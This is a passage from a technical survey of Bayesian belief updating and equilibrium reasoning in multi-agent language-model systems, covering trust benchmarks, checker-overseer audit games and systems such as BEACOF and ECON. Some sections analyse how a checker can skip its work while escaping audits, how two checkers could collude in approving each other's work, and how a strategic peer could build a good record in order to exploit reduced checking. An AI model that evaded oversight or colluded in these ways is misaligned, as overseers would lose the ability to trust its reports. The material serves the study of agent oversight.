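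The beliefs decoded from the model trained on the program's recommendations were also closer to the program's. To test whether the model used these beliefs, Tsvilodub and colleagues altered its internal activity to insert a different belief about the user. In 77% of cases, its recommendation then changed if the new belief required a change and stayed the same if it did not. The figure for the other model was 52%, which is close to chance. In the model's later layers, a probe could still read the belief, but altering it there no longer had an effect. A probe can therefore find information that plays no part in the decision at that point.

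A similar method could train checkers to judge their peers, if a designer could calculate the right posteriors. The flight task made that calculation easy because each user had fixed preferences and always chose the best flight. If a peer adapts to how others judge it, the designer would need new training examples whenever the peer's strategy changed.

### Computing the update outside the model

A designer can have a program calculate the posterior instead of asking the model for it. The beta reputation rule is a simple example. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that Bayesian beliefs belong in the control layer, the software that decides which models and tools to use, and need not exist inside the language model. The program can store its beliefs between conversations, give the same answer every time and show exactly how it calculated that answer.

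A system can describe its updates as Bayesian without doing any of this. *Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Wang, Wu et al., 2025) describes agents that make "Bayesian-style" updates by prompting a language model to revise its beliefs. The agents communicated 64–79% less than those in the strongest alternative system and finished tasks 4–28% more efficiently, so the beliefs were useful, but no formula constrains them. The same caution applies to the social-simulation system that aims for PBE and claims guaranteed consistency.

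Even a program that applies Bayes' rule perfectly can go wrong if it misjudges its input. It will be overconfident if it counts copies of one model as independent peers, and it can also receive a garbled version of what a peer reported. Suppose a peer is right 80% of the time and the program starts with a belief of 0.5 that a patch works, so one approval should raise that belief to 0.80. If a language model reads the peer's messages for the program and confuses approvals with objections 10% of the time, an approval should raise the belief to only 0.74. A program that doesn't allow for these mistakes will still go to 0.80.

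In one version of the negotiation system in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, a language model gives each party a trust score between 0 and 1 after every episode, with no prescribed criteria, and a fixed formula mixes this with the old score. If the old score counts for 70%, a party with an old score of 0.5 that is given a 0.9 moves to 0.62. If it deserved a 0.3, it should have moved to 0.44, and the formula can't correct the model's mistake. The formula also isn't Bayes' rule, because it gives strong and weak evidence the same weight.

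Replacing the model's judgement with a recorded outcome can introduce a different error. In the game used in *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026), agents announce whether they will join a stag hunt, which succeeds only if they coordinate, or hunt hares alone. An outside rule gives an agent credit if its announcement matches the group's result, so an agent that honestly promises to hunt the stag gets no credit when another agent ruins the hunt. The paper therefore cautions against reading the resulting weights as measures of truthfulness or of a model's internal trust.

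Designers can reduce some of these errors by testing how often a model misreads messages whose meaning is known and including that error rate in the likelihoods, as in the calculation that gave 0.74. But the error rate depends on the peer's strategy. A checker that wants approval benefits from writing messages that the reader will misjudge, so a rate measured on honest messages may be too low.

A correct posterior also has to reach the model in a form it can use. Chu and Huang gave models the exact probabilities in 24 of their scenarios. This removed some errors and created others.

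## Whether agents act on their beliefs about peers

An agent can hold correct beliefs about a peer and still choose badly. In the game between a checker and an overseer, an overseer that is correctly 92.1% sure that approved work is sound loses 0.563 by auditing it, because accepting is worth 0.763 and auditing 0.2. This violates sequential rationality. An overseer that audits because it wrongly thinks the work is only 60% likely to be sound takes the same action but violates belief consistency instead.

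### Measuring the cost of a choice

To tell these failures apart, a researcher first has to fix the belief. The prompt can state every relevant probability, so that Bayes' rule allows only one answer, or it can supply the posterior itself. Otherwise, the researcher has to elicit the model's belief or decode it. The next step is to calculate the expected cost of each action, working back from the last decision. Chu and Huang write this cost as

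Q(h, a) = expected immediate cost + Σ P(o | h, a) × V(h, a, o)

Here h is the history so far, a is an action, o is what the agent might observe next, and V is the lowest expected cost from that point on. The regret of an action, Q(h, a) − V(h), is how much its expected cost exceeds that of the best action.

The best option here is the best one for an agent with the same information. An overseer who knew which work was sound would accept it and audit the rest, earning 0.937 on average after an approval. The overseer that audits everything earns 0.737 less. Of that shortfall, 0.174 comes from not knowing which work is sound and 0.563 from choosing badly given what it knows. Okcu and colleagues divided losses the same way in their maze experiment, using decoded beliefs and values inferred from the model's moves. Reasoning reduced the loss from bad choices from 0.467 to 0.268, while the loss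 from uncertainty rose from 0.214 to 0.314.

People often don't choose the best action given their own stated beliefs. Costa-Gomes and Weizsacker (2008), in *Stated beliefs and play in normal-form games*, had people play 14 two-player games with three actions per player and state what they expected their opponents to do. On average, players failed to choose the best action for their stated belief in almost half of the games. Wolff and Folli (2024), in *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?*, list experiments in which people chose the best action for their stated belief between 52% and 89% of the time. The highest rate came from games with only two actions, where random choice would score 50%.

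Wolff and Folli suggest that people with uncertain beliefs draw a new estimate each time they need one. Their participants often gave different probabilities when asked again seven seconds later. A mismatch between a person's stated belief and their action can therefore mean that the belief changed between questions, not that the person ignored it.

Kingston and colleagues also asked models for their actions and beliefs in separate prompts. The models' actions were best responses to their stated beliefs 39% to 53% of the time, compared with 36% to 38% by chance. In games where a model's action usually varied with the situation, two models beat chance by 17 and 19 percentage points, and the third fell 4 points below it. Only the belief prompt told the model to assume an opponent who could not be exploited, which may explain part of the mismatch between actions and beliefs.

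Sobotka and colleagues found that, in repeated games against a fixed opponent, the best response to a model's decoded belief would have earned more than the model's own play about 95% of the time. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' actions but did not consistently raise their payoffs. The prompt limited the models to a single-letter answer, so this result may not carry over to models that reason at length before acting.

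### One scenario worked through

Chu and Huang's benchmark states how a peer behaves and what every action costs, so it avoids the problem of measuring beliefs. In one of its 324 scenarios, an agent must complete three jobs: a small one in area X, one in area Y and a larger one in X. It can delegate each job to a peer for free or pay for a backup that always succeeds. Failures cost 4, 8 and 12 respectively, and backups cost 1.8, 2.6 and 3.5.

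In each area, the peer has a 70% chance of being good. A good peer succeeds 90% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time. After the first job, a software change has a 40% chance of redrawing the peer's ability in X, with good and bad equally likely.

The peer succeeds at the first job with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72. A success raises the probability that it is good at X to 0.63 ÷ 0.72 = 0.875, and the possible software change lowers this to 0.6 × 0.875 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.725. The peer would then succeed at the last job with probability 0.735, so delegating has an expected cost of 12 × 0.265 = 3.18. That is less than the 3.5 for a backup. The same steps give the other expected costs:

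| Decision | Delegate | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| First X job, including all later costs | 6.63 | 7.54 |
| Y job | 2.24 | 2.60 |
| Last X job, if the peer succeeded at the first | 3.18 | 3.50 |
| Last X job, if the peer failed at the first | 5.88 | 3.50 |
| Last X job, if a backup did the first | 3.94 | 3.50 |

Paying for a backup on the first job has a regret of 0.91. Of this, 0.68 is the extra cost of the job itself, and 0.23 is the value of what the agent would have learned about its peer. The result of the Y job should not affect the last decision, because the peer's abilities in the two areas are independent.

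### How seven models chose

Chu and Huang calculated the expected cost of every action in every possible history, then ran seven models through each scenario once. In the table, regret is a percentage of the difference in expected cost between the best and worst actions. The last two columns cover smaller sets of scenarios in which the best first decision was either not to buy a test or to accept a higher immediate cost to learn about a peer.

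| Model | All three decisions optimal | Average regret | Bought a needless test (of 32) | Paid to learn (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0.2% | 0 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 3.7% | 26 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 1.2% | 5 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 3.0% | 13 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 6.7% | 29 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 8.0% | 21 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 5.2% | 14 | 3 |

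Sol's result shows that a current model can act almost optimally when it knows the rules of its peer's behaviour. The scores of DeepSeek and Qwen partly reflect formatting, because an answer the software could not read counted as an error and ended the scenario. As a result, DeepSeek never reached 82 of its 972 decisions and Qwen never reached 98.

A test is worth buying only if its result could change what the agent does. Suppose the overseer who is 92.1% sure of some approved work can consult a second checker that is right 60% of the time. An objection would lower the overseer's belief to 88.6%, still above the 73.3% below which it should stop accepting the work. The overseer should therefore accept the work whatever the second checker's verdict, so the test has no value, even though it would make the overseer's belief more accurate. Of the 108 needless tests that the models bought, 61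 had no value for this reason.

The other 47 had some value, but less than their price. In one scenario, a test cost 0.30 and reduced later costs by only 0.046 on average, yet every model except Sol bought it. In 42 scenarios testing was optimal, but Haiku skipped the test in eight of them and Qwen in five.

Learning from ordinary work was harder for some models than buying a test. In a route-planning scenario, an agent could reserve the routes proposed by two advisers, at an expected immediate cost of 1.837, or use one adviser's route, at 1.860. Reserving both would reveal only whether at least one route worked, while using one would show whether that adviser was right, which would help with later choices. Using one route therefore added 0.023 to the expected immediate cost but reduced the expected total cost by 0.60, from 9.282 to 8.681.

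Sonnet chose the lower immediate cost in 14 of the 15 scenarios of this kind. Seven of these had a counterpart in which the agent could buy the same kind of information through an explicit audit. Sonnet bought the audit in all seven counterparts, but it never chose the informative way of dividing the work in the matching scenarios. How often an agent checks its peers is therefore a poor measure of how well it learns about them.

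Chu and Huang also wrote 36 pairs of histories and asked models for the next decision after each history. The best action differed between the two histories in 31 pairs and was the same in five. Sequential rationality requires optimal choices even after histories that an agent's own play might never produce, and written histories can test those choices. Gemini, Sonnet and DeepSeek correctly changed or kept their action in every pair, but they chose the optimal action after both histories in only 97%, 86% and 94% of pairs, respectively.

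In one pair, which concerned contracts, the best choice was to keep the default contract after a peer passed a quality check and to switch to one that rewarded performance after a failure. Gemini and Sonnet chose the performance contract after a pass and a more protective guaranteed contract after a failure. They responded to the evidence but chose too much protection each time.

### Supplying the correct belief

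Bad beliefs do not seem to explain all of the models' bad choices, since models still made errors when given the exact posterior. Chu and Huang compared decisions made with and without it in 24 scenarios, after identical histories. With the posterior, Luna corrected four of its six errors but made three new ones, and Haiku corrected six of eight but made five new ones, a net gain of one correct decision for each. Sol made no errors without the posterior and one with it.

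New errors offset less of the improvement in the other models. Across all seven models, 396 comparisons had readable answers both with and without the posterior, and these included 18 corrections and 10 new errors. Qwen solved 20 of the 24 scenarios with the posterior and 12 without it, but only two of its corrections came from comparisons where both answers were readable. Each scenario ran only once per condition, so some of the changes in either direction may be random.

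The posterior also leaves the hardest part of some decisions to the agent. It gives the probability that a peer is good at each task, but the agent must still work out the expected loss from each action and what the action would reveal. Supplying the expected losses too would separate the remaining errors further, but it would do most of the agent's reasoning for it.

### Trust measured by what agents pay

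In ordinary use, agents aren't told their peers' probabilities, so they have to learn them from experience. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measured how that experience changes an agent's willingness to check. Four agents each hold the answer to one part of a password. They can see who has endorsed an answer to each part, but not the answers themselves. In each round, an agent can pass, pay one coin to solve another agent's puzzle, or submit a password.

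A correct password frees everyone, while a wrong one kills the agent that submitted it. If no one submits a password, one agent dies at random. Three agents used the model under test, and the fourth followed a script that controlled when it was wrong. Chen measured trust by how much less the models checked than copies of themselves with no memory of earlier games.

| Model | Checks per game without memory | Checks per game with a reliable peer |
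|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 |

Failures reversed the reduction in checking. When the scripted agent was right for three games and then wrong for two, Opus's average rose from 1.3 checks per game to 2.5 and Sonnet's from 2.2 to 2.9. After a single failure in the first game, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at the agent that had failed, compared with 7% without memory. Opus and Sonnet aimed about a quarter of their checks at that agent, much the same share as without memory.

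Trust recovered more slowly than it formed, and it depended on when failures occurred. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at the peer that had failed when the failures came in the first two games, but only 24% when they came in the first and fifth. Chen argues that this departs from a rule that counts evidence, because the second pattern contains the more recent failure. This behavior could still be consistent with Bayes' rule if the agent thinks peers sometimes break down for a while, since two failures in a row are then stronger evidence of a breakdown.

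Too little trust lowered scores. GPT-5.1 scored highest in every condition and Gemini Flash scored lowest. In games with an unreliable peer, 99% of Flash's deaths came from rounds in which nobody submitted a password. But Chen did not calculate the best policy or measure beliefs separately, so the experiment cannot show whether Flash distrusted its peers or trusted them and checked anyway. The samples were also small, with five runs per model for the reliable peer and ten for each pattern of failures.

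### The trust-agreement gap

In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues measured beliefs and outcomes separately. Five agents negotiated a project with five issues, each with four options. A deal needed four votes, and one agent's secret goal was for every negotiation to fail. The same agents met for 20 negotiations of up to 15 rounds, and every negotiation had at least seven possible deals that met the minimum demands of all four honest agents.

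After each negotiation, agents updated a trust score for every peer by one of three methods:

- In the beta method, the beta reputation rule set the score from the model's counts of good and bad conduct, such as kept or broken commitments.
- In the rubric method, the model scored five kinds of behaviour, such as how often a peer cast a deciding vote against a deal, and chose how to weight them.
- In the free-form method, the model chose its own criteria.

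Agents carried only the scores into the next negotiation. In the main setting, where two of the honest agents were hard bargainers, 82.5% to 100% of assessments gave the saboteur the lowest score by the fifth negotiation. The beta method was the most dependable across the two models Sarker and colleagues focused on, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Sarker and colleagues then asked how much of this knowledge went unused. The trust-agreement gap is the highest agreement rate a model could reach with its trust scores, under any instruction on how to use them, minus the rate it actually reaches. Nobody can try every instruction, but any instruction that raises agreement gives a minimum size for the gap. To find such a minimum, they replayed the scores agents had formed without guidance and told the agents how to use them in proposals and votes.

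The largest effects came from Grok in a second setting with one hard bargainer. Without trust scores, its groups agreed in 45.5% of negotiations.

| Method | Scores only | Same scores with guidance | Minimum gap | Guidance from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta | 35.5% | 66.0% | 30.5 points | 68.5% |
| Rubric | 37.0% | 65.0% | 28.0 points | 58.0% |
| Free-form | 45.0% | 61.5% | 16.5 points | 68.5% |

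The best results were 23 percentage points above the rate without trust scores. Scores without guidance never raised agreement significantly for either model. Guidance alone was not enough, since free-form scores beat random scores by 13 points and identical scores for every peer by 19.5 points under the same instructions.

The benefit varied widely. With two hard bargainers, the minimum gaps for Grok were only 3.5 to 8 points, and the confidence intervals included zero. Gemini gained at most 16 points from trust scores, and guidance made little difference to how it used them.

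Many negotiations failed because one honest agent joined the saboteur in rejecting an acceptable deal. Suppose the deal is worth 77 to that agent, no deal is worth 67, and the agent hopes for a later deal worth 92. If its vote is decisive, rejecting makes sense only if the chance of getting the better deal is above (77 − 67) ÷ (92 − 67) = 40%. The agents usually knew who the saboteur was, but in their private reasoning they almost never recognised that their own vote was decisive because the saboteur would predictably reject the deal.

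A positive gap does not prove that any one agent violated sequential rationality, because the guidance changed the behaviour of all four honest agents at once, and sequential rationality concerns changes by one agent at a time. A hard bargainer might have been right to hold out, given how the others behaved without guidance. Reaching agreement is also not the same as earning a higher payoff, although in the two best conditions the honest agents' average gain over their minimum demands rose by 43% to 45%.

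### Peers that respond

Most of these studies test how an agent chooses when its peer's behaviour is fixed. The peers in Chu and Huang's study follow stated probabilities, the peer in Chen's follows a script, and the opponents in Sobotka and colleagues' repeated games never change strategy. The negotiators in Sarker and colleagues' study do respond to each other, but the researchers kept the saboteur's instructions the same and did not calculate any agent's best response. PBE requires all the agents' strategies to be best responses to one another. Fudenberg and Tirole's version, as Konicki and colleagues describe it, requires a Nash equilibrium at every stage.

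This matters because trusting a peer can change how it behaves. Suppose a checker can either examine work, which lowers its payoff by 0.2, or approve it without looking, and that it loses 2 if an audit exposes a wrong verdict. As before, 30% of the work is flawed and the overseer has the same payoffs. If the checker always examines the work, the overseer's best response is never to audit an approval. But a checker that expects no audits gains 0.2 by not looking. Approved work is then only 70% likely to be sound, so the overseer should audit it, which gives the checker a reason to examine the work again.

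The two strategies are best responses to each other when the overseer audits a third of approvals and the checker skips the examination 85% of the time. Approving without looking then has an expected penalty of 0.3 × ⅓ × 2 = 0.2, the same as the cost of looking. Approved work is 73.3% likely to be sound, so the overseer is indifferent between accepting and auditing. A benchmark whose checker is always careful would count all these audits as needless. Similarly, GPT-5.1 benefited from checking Chen's scripted agent much less, but a strategic peer could have built a good record to exploit the reduced checking.

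An agent whose peers respond to its actions also has to predict more than their next move. Kang argues that we should not expect agents that best-respond one period at a time to reach equilibria that depend on future consequences. In the deal between two colluding checkers, such an agent would report its peer immediately. That would help an overseer, but the same short-sightedness would also end honest cooperation whose benefits come only later.

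## Systems built to approximate an equilibrium

BEACOF, the social-simulation system mentioned earlier, takes PBE as its model, whereas none of the systems in the experiments above was designed to aim for an equilibrium. Fang, Li and colleagues describe BEACOF in *Belief-Driven Multi-Agent Collaboration via Approximate Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium for Social Simulation*. They argue that groups of agents that always cooperate slide into groupthink, while groups that always argue reach deadlock. Their agents therefore choose how to treat their peers and can change this as the conversation develops.

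### One round of BEACOF

An agent's type in BEACOF is a list of capabilities, such as logic, rhetoric and empathy, each with a fixed value between 0 and 1. Its peers can't observe these values. A separate language model, the coordinator, manages the conversation, and each round has five steps:

1. The coordinator reads the conversation so far and gives each agent a payoff from 0 to 10 for each of three modes: cooperation, competition and "coopetition", which combines partial agreement with rebuttal.
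2. It predicts how likely each agent is to choose each mode, and sends the payoffs and predictions to everyone.
3. Each agent chooses the mode with the highest expected payoff and writes a message in that style.
4. The coordinator scores the message from 0 to 1 on each capability and states its confidence in each score, also from 0 to 1.
5. Every other agent updates its belief about the agent that wrote the message.

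The update is a weighted average:

new belief = (old weight × old belief + confidence × score) ÷ (old weight + confidence)

Every belief starts at 0.5 with a weight of 0.5. If the coordinator gives a message 0.2 for logic with a confidence of 0.9, each peer's belief about the writer's logic becomes

(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 + 0.9) = 0.31

The new weight is λ × 0.5 + 0.9, where λ is a forgetting factor of at most 1. If λ is 0.8, the weight is 1.3. A score of 0.8 with a confidence of 0.5 in the next round would then bring the belief back up to 0.44. A lower λ makes old scores count for less, as in the beta reputation rule.

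Without forgetting, Bayes' rule gives the same average if each score is the true capability plus normally distributed noise and the confidence is the noise's precision (one divided by its variance). A confidence of 0.9 would then mean a standard deviation of 1.05, which is wider than the whole scale. The confidences therefore make sense only as relative weights, and the coordinator sets them without checking them against its past errors.

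The conversation ends after four rounds, or earlier if at least one agent's beliefs have moved by less than 0.05 for three rounds in a row. It can therefore end at most one round early.

### Results in court, conversation and medicine

Fang and colleagues tested BEACOF on 100 criminal cases argued by opposing agents, 100 conversations between agents with assigned personas, and 200 medical exam questions. They compared it with CAMEL, a system in which agents always cooperate, and with debate systems in which they always compete. All figures in the table are percentages. The F1 score rises when a system cites the relevant laws and falls when it cites irrelevant ones.

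| Task and measure | Model | Always cooperate | Always compete | BEACOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court, laws cited (F1) | Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3 | 13.4 | 16.9 |
| Court, laws cited (F1) | Gemma 3 12B | 24.6 | 36.7 | 38.0 |
| Court, laws cited (F1) | Qwen3 30B | 22.5 | 39.4 | 41.4 |
| Conversation, contradictions (lower is better) | Llama 3.1 8B | 14.6 | 12.1 | 11.9 |
| Conversation, contradictions (lower is better) | Gemma 3 12B | 23.1 | 15.1 | 14.5 |
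| Conversation, contradictions (lower is better) | Qwen3 30B | 29.7 | 26.0 | 13.3 |
| Medicine, correct answers | Llama 3.1 8B | 52.2 | 34.5 | 52.2 |
| Medicine, correct answers | Gemma 3 12B | 54.5 | 31.2 | 55.5 |
| Medicine, correct answers | Qwen3 30B | 84.8 | 71.8 | 84.7 |

BEACOF's strength is that it never does badly, whereas each fixed mode fails on some task. Its gains over the better fixed mode are mostly small, though it halved contradictions with Qwen. On the medical questions it only matched the agents that always cooperate. With Qwen it scored 84.67% to their 84.83%, a gap of a third of a question out of 200. A third system, ReConcile, whose agents vote and state their confidence, tied with BEACOF on Gemma and did worse on the other two models.

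The court results also look less favourable when judged by the verdict itself. With Qwen, BEACOF predicted the right range for the prison sentence in 49.9% of cases, compared with 53.7% for the competing agents. It predicted the right range for the fine in 50.7%, behind both fixed modes. Fang and colleagues report no results for a single agent working alone, so their experiments can't show whether discussion between agents improved the results.

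Removing the belief updates cut Llama's court score from 16.9 to 10.6, below both fixed modes. Holding each agent to one mode lowered the diversity of its conversation from 36.9 to 32.5. The system evidently depends on the coordinator's scores. But this comparison doesn't test the updating rule, because an agent given only the coordinator's latest score might have done just as well.

In one medical case, the first agent settled on polycystic ovary syndrome, overlooking details that ruled it out, and the second agent agreed. In the next round, the coordinator judged that the exchange was adding almost nothing, and the second agent's belief in its peer fell sharply. The second agent then switched from cooperation to coopetition and questioned the diagnosis, and the pair reached the right answer. This is how a remedy for groupthink should work, but the correction depended on the coordinator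 not sharing the agents' mistake. If the coordinator had also favoured the wrong diagnosis, it would probably have scored the first agent highly and given the second no reason to object.

### The case for an approximation

An approximate equilibrium is usually one in which no agent could gain more than a small amount, ε, by changing its own strategy. This possible gain is called the agent's regret. An approximate PBE requires low regret at every information set and beliefs close to those that Bayes' rule gives.

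Fang and colleagues argue that exact PBE is out of reach for a system like theirs, and they are right about much of the calculation. Capabilities vary continuously, so an exact belief about one peer would have to cover infinitely many combinations of them. Messages are free text, and nobody can write down the probability that a peer with 0.7 for logic and 0.4 for rhetoric would produce a given paragraph. Using one estimate and one weight per capability replaces this calculation with simple arithmetic. Leaving the scoring to a coordinator also saves space in each agent's limited context.

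The argument is weaker for the choice of mode, because there are only three modes. A designer could run agents of known ability and count how often each kind chooses each mode. If strong reasoners compete in 60% of comparable situations and weak ones in 30%, a peer's decision to compete doubles the odds that it is a strong reasoner, but BEACOF never makes this calculation.

### Beliefs without strategies

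Fang and colleagues describe belief consistency as "structurally guaranteed" by their update formula. But belief consistency depends on how likely each type of peer is to make a move under its strategy, and the formula doesn't include that probability. It uses the coordinator's score as a measurement of the peer instead.

The difference can reverse the direction of an update. In the earlier game between a checker and an overseer, an approval lowered the belief that the checker was honest from 0.8 to 0.737. Suppose a designer added honesty to BEACOF's list of capabilities, with a starting belief of 0.8 and a weight of 0.5. If the coordinator scored a well-argued approval at 0.9 for honesty, with a confidence of 0.9, the belief would rise to 0.86.

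The agents always hold the same belief about a given peer, because they all start at 0.5 with the same weight, receive the same scores and apply the same formula. An agent that has privately caught a peer in an error therefore cannot include this in its belief. Any mistake in the coordinator's score also affects every agent's belief.

It is also unclear how much these beliefs influence the choice of mode. The formula for an agent's best response uses predictions based on its beliefs, but in the published algorithm the coordinator makes the predictions from the conversation and its own payoffs. An agent's beliefs enter the prompt for its message, after it has chosen its mode. They can still affect the choice indirectly, because the history the coordinator reads includes its earlier scores.

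Fang and colleagues prove that if λ is below 1 and the coordinator's scores are correct on average, each belief eventually stays near the peer's true capability, with an error variance of order (1 − λ)σ², where σ² bounds the variance of the scores. If the coordinator overrates fluent writers by 0.2, however, beliefs about them will settle around 0.2 too high. The result also applies only after unlimited rounds, but BEACOF stops after four. Even with perfect scores, the proof would show only that beliefs settle, not that the agents' strategies are best responses.

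### Regret under the coordinator's payoffs

To test sequential rationality, Fang and colleagues measured each agent's regret over its choice of mode, given what its peers did. They write that average regret stayed below 0.5 on the 10-point scale, but three of their nine averages are higher: 0.772 for Llama and 0.535 for Gemma in court, and 0.742 for Gemma in conversation. They also conclude that larger models consistently have lower regret, but this holds only in court. On the medical questions, for example, Gemma averaged 0.012 and the larger Qwen averaged 0.031.

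The more serious problem is that the coordinator assigns the payoffs. If it scores cooperation at 7 and competition at 6 when competition would expose an error, an agent that cooperates still has zero regret. Regret is also low when the coordinator scores the options almost equally. If it gives the three modes 7.00, 6.99 and 6.98, even an agent that chooses at random will look almost perfectly rational. Chu and Huang's measure of regret avoided both problems because their scenarios fixed the real costs in advance.

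The published prompt requires the coordinator to give one payoff for each agent in each mode, regardless of what the other agents do. If the system uses only these numbers, an agent's predictions about its peers can't affect its choice, so each agent faces a separate decision rather than a game.

Even with correct payoffs, this regret would cover only part of sequential rationality. It compares three modes in the current round, so it can't detect an agent that chooses the right mode and then writes a misleading message. It also leaves out effects on later rounds and situations that never arose in play. An average of 0.5 could come from zero regret in nineteen rounds and the maximum of 10 in the twentieth.

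Fang and colleagues did not test for collusion. Two agents that had agreed to approve each other's work could both choose cooperation, write persuasive messages and receive high scores. The types in BEACOF describe a peer's abilities but not its goals, so an agent's beliefs could not include a suspicion that two peers are working together. A designer worried about collusion would have to include it among the possible types, just as Kang's agents must give some weight to their peers' actual strategies.

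### What other systems call a belief

Researchers also claim an equilibrium for two other systems, though neither is designed for PBE. Xie, Zhou and colleagues designed ECON, presented in *From Debate to Equilibrium*, to reach a Bayesian Nash equilibrium among agents that never see each other's answers. In *Everyone Contributes!*, by Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), agents work one after another on the same task and each is rewarded for its contribution, as in a public-goods game.

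| | BEACOF | ECON | Public-goods mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent's belief | Scores for each peer's capabilities | A list of 128 or 256 learned numbers | A description of the task, the context and the agent's place in the order |
| Source of the belief | The coordinator's scores and a fixed formula | A small trained network for each agent | Software that encodes these features |
| Equilibrium sought | PBE | Bayesian Nash | Subgame-perfect |
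| Proof offered | Beliefs settle near the truth if scores are unbiased | An equilibrium exists, and regret grows slowly | One equilibrium exists, and everyone contributes in it |
| Measurements | Task results, and regret under the coordinator's payoffs | Accuracy and amount of text used | Quality of answers and amount of text used |

### ECON

In ECON, a coordinator writes a hint of about 50 tokens on how to approach the question. Three agents then answer separately, and the coordinator combines their answers. Each agent has a network that turns that agent's history into a belief and uses the belief to set two numbers that control how the language model picks words. One is the temperature, which sets how random the choice is.

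These two settings are the agent's actions in the game, so in equilibrium no agent could raise its expected reward by changing how it sets them. Even then, an agent might not give the best answer or trust the right peers. Xie and colleagues separately prompt each model to imagine how the others might answer and to align its solution with Bayesian Nash equilibrium, but they don't report whether the models guessed correctly.

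The agents answer separately, which prevents an information cascade. However, the reward encourages similar answers, because part of it depends on how closely an agent's answer resembles the coordinator's final output. The rest depends on how the coordinator judges the answer's quality and its contribution to the group. An agent that is right when the coordinator is wrong can therefore score poorly on every part of the reward.

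Xie and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists, but this does not show that the agents reach it. They also derive an upper bound on total regret of order N√T ÷ (1 − γ), for N agents, T steps and a discount factor γ. Quadrupling the number of steps doubles this bound, so the bound on average regret per step halves.

The proof assumes that each agent's beliefs stay close to the coordinator's, so it partly assumes the agreement. One part of the proof also needs a learning rate proportional to 1/√t at step t, along with the standard condition that the squares of the learning rates have a finite sum. These two conditions contradict each other, because the squares are proportional to 1/t and their sum is infinite. Xie and colleagues show that regret in a debate grows in proportion to T, but they assume that one debater's gain is another's loss, whereas agents that debate a mathematics problem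 usually share the goal of finding the right answer.

With Llama 3.1 70B, ECON solved 81.5% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, while a three-round debate solved 71.6% and used a third more tokens. The equilibrium may have had little to do with the higher score, since ECON solved 71.4% without the coordinator's hint, about the same as the debate.

Xie and colleagues also report an average improvement of 14% after the agents reached equilibrium. Their training stops when the coordinator's output and the training error stabilize and the average reward is high enough. These criteria don't test whether an agent could gain by changing its strategy, so the 14% is better evidence that the training helps than that the agents reached an equilibrium.

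### The public-goods mechanism

In a public-goods game, each player pays for its own contribution but shares the benefit with everyone, so each is tempted to let the others do the work. Liang and colleagues try to remove this temptation from a chain of three agents. An agent sees either the previous agent's answer or all the earlier ones, then writes its own, and the last answer is the group's. Its reward is

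R = −cost + (ρ ÷ n) × C − P (if C is below B) + γ × (c ÷ B) × C

Here c is the quality of the agent's own answer, C is the quality of the final answer, n is the number of agents and B is the quality needed for success. P is a penalty for failure, ρ sets the size of the shared benefit and γ sets the size of a bonus for contributing.

Liang and colleagues give conditions for a unique subgame-perfect equilibrium in which every agent contributes and the task succeeds. One condition is that ρ exceeds n times the highest marginal cost, which is the cost of one more unit of quality. With three agents and a highest marginal cost of 1, ρ must be above 3. If an extra unit of quality adds one unit to the final result, the agent that provides it then gains more than its marginal cost, so it has no incentive to free-ride even without the bonus.

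The proof in Liang and colleagues' 2025 preprint treats the final result as the sum of all contributions, but in the system the first agent's work matters only if later agents use it. According to the proof, every agent contributes the maximum, but in the preprint's numerical example the three agents contribute 0.267, 1 and 1. The example allows contributions of zero, which the theorem rules out, so it doesn't confirm the theorem. The conference version changed the bonus but kept the same conditions.

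No agent in this game has private information about its type, so subgame-perfect equilibrium is enough. For the same reason, the mechanism doesn't address whom to trust. The agent's "belief" doesn't include a probability that its predecessor is right.

Training with this reward raised the score of a chain of three identical Qwen models from 77% to 94% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when each model saw only the previous answer. However, a single Qwen model given worked examples scored 92%, so most of the gain made up for a loss that the chain had caused. Liang and colleagues didn't try training the chain with a simpler reward, such as the quality of the final answer alone.

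The order of the agents strongly affected scores. Chains that ended with the smallest of three different models scored 61–72% on GSM8K, and the others scored 90–96%. Showing agents more of the earlier work didn't reliably help. On the MMLU exam questions, four of the six possible orders scored higher when each agent saw only the previous answer, and one scored higher when agents saw all the earlier work.

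### Bayes' rule for each agent

Some newer designs keep a separate belief for each agent. *PPAI* (2026) treats choosing an agent to handle a request as a Bayesian game. Each user's software asks the candidate agents for information such as their processing time, then updates its beliefs about them by Bayes' rule. The paper proves that an equilibrium exists and that users reach one in finitely many steps if they take turns choosing their best option. The proof uses a single quantity that changes in the same way as the payoff of whichever user is choosing, so a series of improvements can't cycle. A checker's honesty is much harder to observe than its processing time, and a dishonest checker would have a reason to misreport its honesty.

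*EpiAgent* (2026) is closer to the problem of agents that judge each other. It models games in which agents have fixed private information. Before planning an action, each agent updates its own belief from the history it has seen. Two agents can therefore hold different opinions of the same peer, which BEACOF does not allow. But agents can also update their beliefs badly, as the models that Sobotka and colleagues tested did in longer games. Even early in a game, the beliefs those models stated followed Bayes' rule much less closely than the beliefs decoded from their activity.

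Designers could test all these systems on games with known solutions, such as the game between a checker and an overseer. They could compare a system's beliefs and choices with the known solution before using the system on court cases or medical questions, where nobody knows the equilibrium.

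## Equilibrium concepts for agents with mistaken beliefs

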